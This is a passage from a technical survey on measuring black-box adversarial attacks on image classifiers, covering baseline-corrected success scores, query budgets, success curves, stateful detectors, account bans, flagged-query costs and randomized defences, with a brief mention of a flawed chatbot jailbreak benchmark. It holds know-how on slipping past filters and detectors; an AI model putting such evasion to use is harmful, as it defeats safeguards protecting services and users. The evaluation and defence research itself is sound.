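Fenaux and Kerschbaum settle the denominator through the rules of a game, which develops an earlier one by Gilmer and colleagues. One run of an attack that starts from a given image goes as follows:

1. The defender trains the classifier.
2. The attacker consults its information oracles. These may include the model oracles described earlier, with their query counters, and others for the training data, the training method and any defence. One more supplies the starting image and its true label, and also the target label if the attack is targeted.
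3. The attacker produces a candidate and checks it with D′, its own version of the defender's distinguisher D. If D′ flags the candidate as adversarial, the attacker tries again, and gives up if it starts to repeat itself.
4. The defender applies D to the final candidate. If D flags it, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise the defender classifies the candidate. The attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the target.

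The run returns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. D′ is normally identical to D, but can differ if the attacker knows only part of the defender's checks. For example, if D rejects candidates with an L∞ distance above 0.2 and the attacker believes the limit is 0.3, a candidate at 0.25 passes D′ and then loses at step 4.

Each run scores one candidate, whereas EV-CSA scores up to N in a single game. The *expected success rate* is the average result over many runs. It is a rate over all images, because an attacker who gives up scores 0 for that run and the rules do not exclude images that the classifier mislabels from the start. In the digit example it is 68% if the attacker submits the 20 mislabelled images unaltered.

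Fenaux and Kerschbaum object that this rate can be deceptive because attacks score higher on classifiers that already perform poorly. An attacker who submits every image unaltered to a classifier that is wrong half the time scores 50%, while an attacker who raises a good classifier's error rate from 5% to 45% scores only 45%.

Their remedy is the difference of squares mentioned earlier, which they call the *relative performance score*. With e measured by playing the same game on unaltered images, it is

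a² − e².

One of their results is for BIA, an attack prepared on substitute models, against ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier. The classifier mislabels 95.56% of the altered images and 24.39% of the unaltered ones. The score is 0.9556² − 0.2439² = 0.9132 − 0.0595 = 0.854, as they report.

In a targeted game, only the target label counts as a win, so unaltered images give a lower baseline. If the digit classifier mislabels 20% of images and spreads those errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, an unaltered image gets the target label only about 2% of the time. Subtracting the full natural error rate from a targeted success rate would therefore correct far too much.

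### What squaring adds

The score can be factored:

a² − e² = (a − e)(a + e).

The difference between the squared rates equals the difference between the rates multiplied by their sum. For BIA against ResNet-50, the difference between the rates is 0.712 and their sum is 1.20, so squaring raises the result to 0.854. Squaring lowers the result when the sum is below 1.

The table compares the score with the plain difference and with r, the share of initially correct labels that the attack makes wrong. ACG is a white-box attack, while AEG, like BIA, is prepared on substitutes. The ACG and AEG rows are for defended classifiers. The values of r come from the conversion formula above, on the assumption that inputs misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

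| Attack and classifier | e | a | a − e | r | a² − e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA, ResNet-50 | 24.39% | 95.56% | 0.712 | 94.1% | 0.854 |
| ACG, ResNet-18 | 47.08% | 74.34% | 0.273 | 51.5% | 0.331 |
| ACG, WideResNet-50-2 | 31.54% | 60.90% | 0.294 | 42.9% | 0.271 |
| AEG, Madry-Adv | 12.9% | 21.6% | 0.087 | 10.0% | 0.030 |
| Digit example | 20% | 68% | 0.480 | 60.0% | 0.422 |

The two ACG rows show that squaring can change a ranking. The attack does better against WideResNet-50-2 by the plain difference, but better against ResNet-18, the worse classifier, by the relative score. This is odd for a score intended to stop rewarding attacks on poor classifiers, but it is defensible because ResNet-18 labelled only about 53% of the images correctly before the attack, so a loss of 27 points is more than half of its original accuracy. The r column ranks the two rows in the same order as the relative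 score.

But r does this without the side effects of squaring. AEG makes Madry-Adv misclassify a tenth of the images it had classified correctly, but the attack's relative score is only 0.03 because squaring shrinks small rates. A perfect attack has a relative score of 1 − e², so the highest possible score depends on the classifier, whereas r is 100% for every perfect attack. Unlike the relative score, r also has a direct meaning as a share of images. Fenaux and Kerschbaum believe their score reflects the trade-offs more fairly than a plain difference, but they give no derivation. Reporting r together with e seems better.

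The correction also depends on data that are often missing. Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed several attack papers that did not report natural error rates, and had to borrow rates from other papers or leave the score blank. The correction also requires a to be a rate over all images. If a paper has already excluded the mislabelled ones, subtracting e² corrects for them twice. In the digit example, this would give 0.6² − 0.2² = 0.32 instead of 0.42.

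Finally, a high baseline may come from a fault in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of jailbreaks in which 31% to 52% of supposedly harmful prompts, depending on the chatbot, succeeded without any attack. Many of the prompts were harmless. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Subtracting the baseline does not fix such a test, because the harmless prompts remain in it. Wrong labels in a set of test images would cause a similar problem.

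### A cryptographic advantage for AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts a baseline, but a different one. Its definitions cover classifiers, chatbots and agents. A system learns a model from data, then uses it to turn inputs into results. A *predicate* φ, a condition that is either true or false, determines whether a result is valid. In the paper's example of a classifier for cats and dogs, φ requires the classifier to label every picture of a cat or a dog correctly and to give neither label to any other input.

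The baseline comes from a property called *completeness*. An algorithm B chooses an input for the system. B may read the *source*, the existing data from which the training data are drawn, but not the model. The system is *p-complete* if its result is valid with probability at least p for every efficient B.

The security game then runs as follows:

1. The system learns in one or more rounds. Depending on its permissions, the attacker may alter the training data or look at the model between rounds.
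2. The attacker chooses an input. It may have permission to see the finished model, or to query it.
3. The system runs once on this input.
4. The attacker wins if the result is invalid and the win is not trivial.

The advantage is

Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

The subtracted quantity, 1 − p, is the error rate that completeness allows, and it has to cover the worst input that anybody could efficiently choose without seeing the model. This can be much higher than the natural error rate. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs but 30% of those taken at night. Since B can choose a night photograph every time, p is at most 0.7. An attack that succeeds 68% of the time then has an advantage of at most 0.38, whereas subtracting the natural error rate would give 0.63.

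Besides picking dark photographs, B may train a substitute model, as it does in one of Villa and colleagues' proofs. B could therefore carry out an attack like BIA, which needs training data and a training method but no access to the real model. If that attack succeeds 95.56% of the time, p is at most 0.0444 and the attack has no advantage. The definition measures what an attacker gains from access to the model or its training, beyond what anyone could achieve with public data, whereas the relative score gives BIA full credit.

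The definition can also wrongly count a classifier as perfectly secure. Suppose the classifier for cats and dogs has only those two answers, and B submits a picture of a horse. Both answers are invalid, so p is 0 and the subtracted term is 1. No attacker can then have a positive advantage.

A tester cannot measure p directly, because that would require finding the worst B. The difference a − e gives only an upper limit on the tested attack's advantage, since 1 − p is at least as large as the natural error rate. For BIA against ResNet-50, this limit is 0.71, although the advantage is at most zero. The value of p is also not unique, because a system that is 0.95-complete is also 0.5-complete. Using the lower value makes every attack look weaker.

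In this game, a win is trivial only if it comes from altering the training data. If the attacker teaches a chatbot that elephants can fly and then asks whether they can, the false answer should not count as a win. A second predicate, ψ, examines the record of the game and rejects such wins. If the attacker cannot alter the training data, ψ is always false and no win is trivial. An attacker who submits an unaltered image that the classifier mislabels therefore wins the run, and only subtracting 1 − p compensates for this. The game also has no starting image or perturbation limit, so a tester who wants these must build them into φ.

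Villa and colleagues state that φ is not something a program can compute. Tests of image classifiers can use the known labels instead, but tests of chatbots need a judge, human or automatic, who makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these affect the result. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. Subtracting a baseline from the same judge cancels the false positives only if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the attack. Even then, the remaining difference is too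 small by a factor of TPR − FPR.

Like the original EV-CSA, the game does not limit queries, so a tester who wants a query budget must add the same counter.

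## What counts as a query, and how success grows with the budget

A tester can enforce a query budget with a single counter, but two attacks tested "with 10,000 queries" may have received very different amounts of information. An answer that lists a score for every label is far more useful to an attacker than a bare label, yet either one counts as a single query. Testers also differ in which calls they count.

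### What an answer contains

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them partly by what the attacked system returns. The table applies the survey's four cases to the digit classifier, after the attacker has slightly altered a 4.

| Feedback | Answer | Where an attacker might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (none) | Malware sent to a victim whose scanner the attacker cannot reach |
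| Label only | 4 | Face recognition that returns "match" or "no match" |
| Top k scores, here k = 2 | 4: 91%, 9: 5% | Public image services with thousands of labels |
| All scores | Ten probabilities | Classifiers with few labels |

Scores are more useful to an attacker than labels. Suppose the attacker can lighten any of 100 pixels, and lightening any one of them slightly lowers the model's score for the label "4" without changing the label it returns. If the attacker sees scores, 101 queries (one for the unaltered image and one for each pixel) show which pixels lower the score most, and the attacker can then lighten those together. If the attacker sees only labels, all 101 queries return "4" and don't show which pixels matter. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% within 10,000 queries, and that of attacks that see all scores at nearly 100%.

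Most real services return scores for a few likely labels, yet only one of the surveyed attacks, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for that case. Suya and colleagues tried to improve on it by adapting the Square Attack, a strong score-based attack that alters random squares of the image. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries and only the top score visible, their version clearly beat the attack by Ilyas and colleagues but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only labels. Existing attacks that use scores can do worse than label-only attacks if nobody has found a good way to use the scores. The best possible attack cannot do worse with scores than without, because an attacker can always ignore them.

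Some papers count an attack's rounds rather than answers. *Dashed Line Defense* points out that one round may take several queries. An attack that sends 50 images per round, for example, uses 10,000 queries in 200 rounds. *STROKE* (2026), which describes an attack that covers small parts of an image, counts rounds of candidate evaluation. These equal queries only if each round sends one image.

The term can even refer to work that involves no answers. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of black-box attacks, also uses "query number budget" to mean the number of steps computed on a substitute model when preparing attacks there. Several of these attacks did best with 10 steps and got worse with more. Extra queries to a deterministic classifier don't have this drawback, because the attacker sees when a candidate works and can stop.

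A budget may cover the whole attack instead of each image. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) allows 150,000 queries in total, which is 150 per image if the attacker has 1,000 images and 15,000 per image if the attacker has ten.

### How attacks spend their queries

A simple score-based attack searches outwards from the starting image:

1. Query the starting image and note the *margin*, the score of the true label minus the highest other score.
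2. Make a small change within the perturbation limit ε and query the result.
3. Keep the change if the margin has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negative, which means that the label is wrong, or until the budget Q runs out.

More elaborate versions query many random changes before each step and use the scores to estimate the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

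A label-based attack can't begin this way because all images near the starting image get the same label. It works inwards instead, from an image that the classifier already labels wrongly:

1. Choose such an image, for example a photograph of something else.
2. Find the point where the label changes on the straight line between this image and the starting image. Each query at the midpoint halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its length.
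3. Test small changes of direction to find out which ones bring this boundary closer.
4. Move in a better direction and repeat from step 2, until the distance is at most ε or the budget runs out.

How much an attack can achieve with a given budget depends mainly on step 3. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) breaks several label-based attacks down into single queries and boundary searches. OPT runs a full boundary search in every direction it tests, while HopSkipJump uses one query per direction, which reveals only whether the label there is right or wrong.

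Suppose HopSkipJump and OPT both test 100 directions per round and a search takes ten queries. HopSkipJump uses 100 single queries and two searches per round, or 120 queries in total, so a budget of 1,000 allows eight rounds. OPT needs more than 1,000 queries for its first round. Its searches return more precise information, but in the tests by Debenedetti and colleagues this did not make up for the extra queries. On ImageNet photographs, OPT took 9,731 queries to reduce the median L2 distance to 10, and HopSkipJump took 1,752.

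A label-based attack starts with a misclassified image and uses its queries to reduce that image's distance from the original. Zheng and colleagues therefore plot distance against the number of queries for these attacks, and plot the success rate only for score-based ones. Given a limit ε, a tester can calculate a label-based attack's success rate from the distances by counting the images whose distance is ε or less after Q queries.

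### Curves, means and medians

Let T be the number of queries an attack needs until its first success on an image, with T infinite if it never succeeds. The success rate at budget Q is the share of images with T ≤ Q:

S(Q) = Pr[T ≤ Q].

The *success curve* plots S(Q) against Q. It never falls as Q grows if the attack proceeds the same way whatever the budget. Some attacks adjust their steps to the budget, for instance by making smaller changes as it runs out, and a tester should run these separately at each Q.

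The curve can also start well above zero. In an untargeted test by Suya and colleagues, the Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, an image with random noise added before the attacker has learned anything.

Papers often report an average number of queries instead of the curve. For example, two attacks might be run on the same 100 images with Q = 10,000. Attack A solves 60 images with 100 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B solves the same 60 with 100 queries each, and another 30 with 2,000 queries each.

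| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at Q = 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate at Q = 10,000 | 60% | 90% |
| Mean queries per success | 100 | 733 |
| Median queries per success | 100 | 100 |
| Mean with each failure counted as Q | 4,060 | 1,660 |

B is at least as good as A on every image, yet its mean number of queries per success is seven times as high, because that mean includes 30 difficult images on which A failed. Those images don't change the median. Zheng and colleagues report the mean and the median over successes only, so readers need the success rate to interpret them.

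*STROKE* counts each failure as Q. If m is the mean per success, this *capped mean* is

S(Q) × m + (1 − S(Q)) × Q.

For B, the capped mean is 0.9 × 733 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,660. The capped mean equals the area above the success curve between 0 and Q, so it is lower for attacks that succeed more often or earlier. But it depends heavily on Q. At Q = 2,000 it is 860 for both attacks, although A succeeds on 60% of the images and B on 90%.

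The curve avoids these problems. *GRAPE* (2026), which presents a search method for expensive queries, reports both the number of queries to the first success and the success rate as the budget grows, because time or the price of a service may limit how many queries an attacker can make. An attacker has a strong reason to prefer B to A with a budget of 10,000 queries, but no reason to with 1,000.

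### What BlackboxBench finds

Zheng and colleagues tested 29 attacks that query the real classifier, 16 using its scores and 13 using its labels. They allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks they allowed 100,000, because most of these did not produce a single adversarial example with only 10,000.

Against ResNet-50, almost all the untargeted score-based attacks reached a high success rate within the budget. The final rate is therefore of little use for ranking them, but they differ in how fast their success rates rise with the number of queries. The rates rose fastest for four attacks that combine queries with substitute models. Among random-search attacks that don't use substitutes, the Square Attack did best.

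Success curves flatten as the query budget grows because images differ in difficulty. Zheng and colleagues found images on which every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries. Their plots of the classifier's decisions around these images showed that the boundary to other labels was far away. An attack solves the easy images first, so its success rate over the first few hundred queries is a poor basis for predicting the rest of the budget. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which describes an attack that alters individual pixels, likewise found that the query limit matters most for difficult images.

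A larger query budget may not be enough to overcome *adversarial training*, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples so that it learns to label them correctly. In BlackboxBench, attacks on classifiers trained this way needed about as many queries per success as attacks on ordinary ones, but succeeded much less often. A tester who looked only at mean queries would conclude that the training had not helped. *RobustBlack* (2024) quadrupled the budget of its two best attacks against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and both still did worse than they had against the ordinary ResNet-50 with the original budget.

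One measure of classifier robustness in BlackboxBench can mislead. Zheng and colleagues divide the mean queries per success by the success rate and treat a higher ratio as a sign of robustness. Suppose the figures for A and B above came from one attack on two classifiers. The ratio would be 100/0.6 = 167 for the first and 733/0.9 = 815 for the second. The second would look much more robust, although the attack fools it on 90% of images and the first on only 60%. The capped mean would rank them correctly at Q = 10,000.

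### Comparisons on unequal terms

Suya and colleagues found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that had less information. For example, ODS-RGF uses four substitute models to choose its queries, but the paper that introduced it compared it with the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues built a simple competitor, Hybrid-Square, which first tries adversarial examples made on the same four substitutes and then runs the Square Attack only on images where these fail.

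| Attack | Uses the substitutes | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as the Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Its apparent advance came from the substitute models, which Hybrid-Square, an obvious alternative, used better. Hybrid-Square's mean of 117 queries suggests that the search was rarely necessary. If trying a prepared example takes one query and the remaining images need as many queries as the Square Attack's average, only about one image in twenty needed the search.

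A query count leaves out the computing time spent on substitutes. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend that testers also report running time, and show that doing so can reverse the ranking of two attacks. They compared two label-based attacks on Inception-v3. BayesOpt, which builds a statistical model to choose each query, had the higher success rate at small query budgets. RayS, which chooses its queries by a rule that needs much less computation, had the higher success rate for a given running time. An attacker who pays for each answer might choose BayesOpt, while one who has the classifier on their own hardware, with its parameters hidden, would choose RayS.

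Perturbation limits have to match too. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports 100% success within 3,500 queries and compares this with attacks that had up to 10,000. The smaller budget makes the result more impressive, but the new attack also had a slightly larger L∞ limit than the others. The limit can greatly affect the success rate. In BlackboxBench, no score-based attack exceeded 31% success at an L∞ limit of 1/255, while all but one reached 100% at 32/255.

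Recent evaluations have changed how results are reported more than how many queries are allowed. *STROKE* gives every result at both 5,000 and 10,000 queries. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) keeps the limit of 10,000 and adds a curve of success rate against queries. It tests whether committing early to one particular wrong label improves an untargeted attack. On four of its five classifiers, the Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images with or without early commitment, so the success rate at 10,000 queries could not show any benefit. On the fifth, ResNet-50, early commitment raised the Square Attack's success rate from 81% to 94% and that of SimBA, a weaker attack, from 43% to 70%. Suya and colleagues had already advised testers to include harder settings, such as targeted attacks and robust classifiers, because easy settings don't reveal differences between attacks.

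### Prices, rate limits and blocked accounts

The limit of 10,000 queries is a convention among researchers. A real service limits attackers by charging for queries, setting rules for use and refusing to answer further queries.

Suppose a service charges $1 for 1,000 answers, and the attacker in the earlier example uses attack B. Giving up on each image after 100 queries costs $10 for all 100 images and yields 60 successes, at about 17 cents each. Continuing to 2,000 queries on the 40 unsolved images costs another $76 and yields 30 more, at about $2.53 each. The attacker needs the success curve to decide whether the later successes are worth the price, because neither the mean nor the final success rate contains this information. A rate limit has a similar effect, but it adds time instead of expense. At 1,000 answers a day, the extra 76,000 queries take 76 days.

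A service can also look for attacks in progress. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of past queries, because an attack typically sends many nearly identical images. Their detector converts each image into a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, then measures the average distance to the most similar earlier queries from the same account. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) describes a version that uses the 50 most similar queries. If the average distance is too small, the defender bans the account.

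*Blacklight* (2020) presents a defence that rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. A rejected call returns no answer, so it doesn't use up Q if Q counts answers received, but the attacker may still spend money and time on it. Blacklight's designers estimate that if the defender clears the query history once a day and the attacker waits for each reset, the fastest successful attack would take about three years. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that such defences have cut the success rate of strong attacks to as little as 0%, although later attacks have evaded some of them. These defences can also flag innocent customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical,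 as an attacker's queries are.

Blocking replaces the fixed budget with a *random stopping time*: the attack ends at a moment that depends on chance and on the queries so far. Let B be the number of answers the attacker receives before the block. The attack succeeds on an image if

T ≤ min(Q, B).

In the simplest model, each query triggers a block with the same probability h, independently of the others, and the attacker starts each image with a new account. The probability of receiving t answers before the block is then (1 − h)^t, so an image that needs t queries contributes only that fraction of a success. For h = 0.001, this is 90.5% for an image that needs 100 queries and 13.5% for one that needs 2,000. With Q = 10,000, the expected success rates are

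- Attack A: 0.6 × 0.905 = 54.3%
- Attack B: 0.6 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.135 = 58.3%

The block comes at the 1,000th query on average, but the results differ from those under a fixed budget of 1,000, where both attacks score 60%. The attacks now fail on some easy images because the block comes early, and succeed on some difficult ones because it comes late. A tester therefore can't replace B with its average.

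Blocking also distorts the mean number of queries per success. For attack B, the mean falls from 733 to 232 because most of the attempts that needed 2,000 queries no longer succeed. A reader who saw only this mean would think the defence had made the attack about three times as efficient.

Real detectors don't block with a constant probability. A detector that compares each query with the previous 50 can't react until it has seen 50. If it then bans an account at the first suspicious query, and the attack's queries are all similar, both A and B fail on every image, since neither succeeds in fewer than 100 queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) considers a detector that compares each query with the previous k and clears its memory after each detection, so it can detect an attack at most once every k + 1 queries. With k = 50, it can make at most one detection in 100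 queries and 39 in 2,000. If the attacker loses an account at each detection, the number of accounts used is a better measure of the resources an attack needs than the number of queries.

### Queries that cost more than others

Many services use a classifier to keep out forbidden content, and an answer of "forbidden" may have consequences for the person who sent it. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query *flagged* if the classifier assigns it to a forbidden class, whether or not it belongs there. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

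cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so in their tests on it they treated the true label of each starting image as forbidden. The table shows the queries that four label-based attacks needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10.

| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
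|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

OPT makes 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack. If each flagged query counts as 100 extra queries, the ratio falls to 1.3. The four attacks in this table rank in the same order however heavily flagged queries are weighted, because the attacks that make fewer queries also have fewer flagged.

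For an untargeted score-based attack, the flagged share would be much higher. It begins at the starting image and stops at the first wrong label, so every query before the last returns the true label. If that label is forbidden, all queries except the successful one are flagged. A ban at the tenth flagged query then has the same effect as a budget of Q = 10.

When an attack trades one kind of query for the other, the price of each kind can change its ranking. Debenedetti and colleagues built a variant of HopSkipJump that makes 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but 350 to 1,400 times more unflagged ones. With the lower figure from each range and the counts in the table, the variant saves about 320 flagged queries and adds about 279,000 unflagged ones. It is cheaper only if a flagged query costs almost 900 times as much as an unflagged one, and they estimate that it costs roughly 1,000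 times as much.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object to evaluations that count only flagged queries. They give an unflagged query a weight of 1 and a flagged one a weight of c*. Counting all queries equally means c* = 1, and counting only flagged queries means c* is infinite. Real services fall in between. Their example is the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, they say, suspends users after about five to ten violations. Suppose the limit is ten violations, and an attacker who reaches either limit opens a new account. A flagged post then uses up a tenth of an account and an unflagged post 1/2,400 of one, so c* = 240. An attack with 100 flagged and a million unflagged queries uses up 10 accounts on the flagged queries and more than 400 on the unflagged ones.

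Both formulas assume that costs add up. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may then slow down the account, block it or have a person review it. In that case, the 300th flagged query doesn't cost the same as the first, and a limit describes the situation better than a fixed cost per query. Under a limit, the attack succeeds only if it reaches its goal before a certain number of flags. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both total and flagged queries, so that readers can insert their own costs. To apply a limit as well, readers need both numbers for each image, because averages do not show how many attacks would have succeeded within it.

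## How success is defined when the classifier is randomised

A success curve is based on the number of queries an attack needs until its first success on an image. If the classifier is randomised, that success may be due to chance, so a tester has candidates with different success probabilities s rather than a fixed set of adversarial examples to count.

Sharad and colleagues show this for MNIST digits. They took 100 candidates from each of several attacks and estimated s for each candidate against a defence that smooths the image. Without random noise, every estimate was 0 or 1. When they also added noise of up to 0.5 to each pixel, many estimates fell between 0 and 1.

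When the classifier is randomised, the measured success rate is a random variable. Suppose an attacker has three candidates, made from three different starting images, that succeed on any single run with probability 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A tester who runs the classifier once on each has a 29% chance of recording a success rate of 0%, a 46% chance of recording 33%, a 22% chance of recording 67% and a 3% chance of recording 100%. Sharad and colleagues average their results over 200 runs for this reason.

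When the classifier is randomised, an attacker who changes nothing can score above zero even if the images mislabelled at the start are excluded. A classifier that labels every image correctly on 90% of draws will mislabel about a tenth of the remaining images on the next draw. *Keep It Real* (2025) encountered this problem with a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. The defended classifier sometimes mislabelled images that it otherwise got right, which made the attack's success rate hard to compare with rates for other defences.

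### Four criteria

Let the attacker have M candidates with success probabilities s₁ to s_M. Published work turns these into a success rate in at least four ways:

- *Single-draw success rate*: the average of the sᵢ.
- *Majority success*: the share of candidates with sᵢ > 1/2.
- *Success within k attempts*: the average of 1 − (1 − sᵢ)^k, if the draws are independent.
- *Success on a fraction q of n installations*: the share of candidates that fool at least qn of n separate copies of the classifier.

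EV-CSA uses the single-draw rate. The majority criterion comes from Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), who add random noise inside the network in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who resubmits the same input until it works once. They call the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor".

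*An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh, 2019) uses the criterion with installations as its robustness metric. An installation is a copy of the classifier on one device, such as a phone or a car. Each copy can have its own *seed*, the number a program uses to generate its random numbers. The attacker can read the network's parameters but not the seeds. Potdevin and colleagues tested n = 128 installations with q between 0.5 and 1.

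The table applies the criteria to the three candidates above and to a second set with the same average s.

| Criterion | s = 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | s = 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 33% | 33% |
| Majority | 0% | 33% |
| Within ten attempts | 96% | 33% |
| At least half of ten installations (expected) | 26% | 33% |

For the first set, the rate within ten attempts is the average of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89.3%, counted once, and 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 99.4%, counted twice. In the second set, every candidate behaves as it would against a deterministic classifier, so all four criteria give the same rate. The single-draw rate is the same for both sets, and which set ranks as more dangerous depends on which of the other criteria is used.

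Each figure in the first column applies to a different kind of attacker. The 33% applies to someone who gets one try with each image, for instance because a bank locks the account after one rejected identity photo. The 96% applies to someone who can keep uploading a forbidden picture until the filter accepts it, and who loses little from each failure. The 0% applies to an attacker who needs a candidate to work most of the time, such as one who alters a road sign that a car's camera will photograph repeatedly. The 26% applies to an attacker who sends one malicious file to ten devices and needs it to get past at least half of their scanners.

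The installation metric includes the other criteria as special or limiting cases. With n = 1 and q = 1, its expected value is the single-draw rate. With q = 1/n, a candidate has to fool only one copy, so the metric measures success within n attempts. With q = 0.5, the metric converges to majority success as n grows, because the share of copies that a candidate fools approaches s. For the three candidates, the metric falls from 26% at n = 10 to about 1% at n = 128.

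Potdevin and colleagues say that the metric should ideally fall quickly to zero as n grows. With independent seeds, it instead falls to the share of candidates whose s exceeds q, which is zero only if there are no such candidates. Their formula also rounds qn down, which matters when n is small. With n = 1 and q = 0.5, it requires zero fooled copies, so every candidate counts as a success, a problem that rounding up avoids.

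### What "majority" means

Nguyen and colleagues say that an attack succeeds if the candidate fools the classifier in the majority of its applications. However, their formal definition is

argmax E[f(x′)] ≠ y,

where f(x′) is the list of scores from one run, E is the average over the classifier's random numbers, and argmax picks the label with the highest average score. This is a different criterion, because an average also depends on how confident each answer is. Suppose a candidate made from a 4 produces two kinds of answer:

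- in 60% of runs, a score of 55% for "9" and 45% for "4";
- in 40% of runs, a score of 5% for "9" and 95% for "4".

The classifier gives the wrong label in most runs, but its average scores are 35% for "9" and 65% for "4". The candidate therefore counts as a success under the wording but not under the formula.

A third version appears when there are more than two labels. If the correct label is "4" and the classifier returns "4" in 40% of runs, "9" in 35% and "7" in 25%, it is wrong in 60% of runs, yet "4" is still the most common label. A tester who reports majority success should therefore state whether a candidate has to be wrong in more than half of the runs, change the most common label, or change the label with the highest average score.

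Nguyen and colleagues assume that their noise leaves the average scores equal to those of the original network. Under the formula, the randomised classifier then has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original. The defence therefore removes none of them, though it can make them harder to find with queries, which is its purpose.

They also define accuracy on unaltered images by single draws but use a different criterion for attack success, so subtracting one kind of rate from the other does not give the effect of an attack. For example, if a two-label classifier labels each image correctly in 60% of runs, its accuracy is 60%, but its natural error rate by majority count is zero.

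### Where the randomness enters

The formula 1 − (1 − s)^k assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. Whether this is true depends on when the classifier generates its random numbers.

- *Per query*: the classifier chooses new numbers every time it answers. The defence that Sharad and colleagues built generates a new random key for each image it classifies.
- *Per installation*: each copy chooses its numbers once and then keeps them.
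- *Fixed by the input*: the classifier computes its numbers from the image and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same noise, while a slightly different image gets unrelated noise.

The table shows the chance of at least one success in ten attempts for a candidate with s = 0.4. In the middle column, the attacker changes one irrelevant pixel before each attempt, which would leave s the same. In the last row, all installations share one key.

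| Randomness | Same image, same copy | Slightly changed image, same copy | Same image, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per query | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Per installation | 40% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Fixed by the input | 40% | 99.4% | 40% |

When the randomness is set once per installation, s is the share of copies that the candidate fools, not a measure of how one copy behaves over time. The candidate either always works on a given copy or never does, so an attacker who can query that copy is in effect attacking a deterministic classifier.

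If the input determines the noise, an attacker gains nothing by resending a failed candidate unchanged, but can get new noise by making an irrelevant change to it. Fixed noise also makes successes repeatable. In EV-CSA, an attacker could query ten variants of a candidate, find one that works, and submit it knowing that it will work again.

Mixed designs are possible. Lucas and colleagues reset the seed before each prediction in one version of a defence, so every image receives the same noise. In other versions, they cycle through up to 100 seeds. With a cycle of three seeds, s can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three attempts in a row use each seed once, so any candidate with s above zero succeeds within three attempts.

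### Whether the attacker or the draw comes first

So far s has belonged to a given candidate. To measure the worst an attacker could do, a tester has to consider the best candidate for each image, and the answer depends on whether the attacker chooses it before or after seeing the classifier's random numbers. Let r stand for those numbers, and let error(r, x′) be 1 if the classifier mislabels x′ when it uses r, and 0 otherwise. For one starting image, the risk is

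- max over x′ of the average over r of error(r, x′), if the attacker chooses first;
- the average over r of the max over x′ of error(r, x′), if the attacker sees the draw first.

In both cases, the maximum is over all candidates within ε, and the overall risk is the average over starting images. If the attacker chooses first, the risk for an image is the largest s of any candidate. This risk is never higher than the risk when the draw comes first, because an attacker who sees the draw can ignore it.

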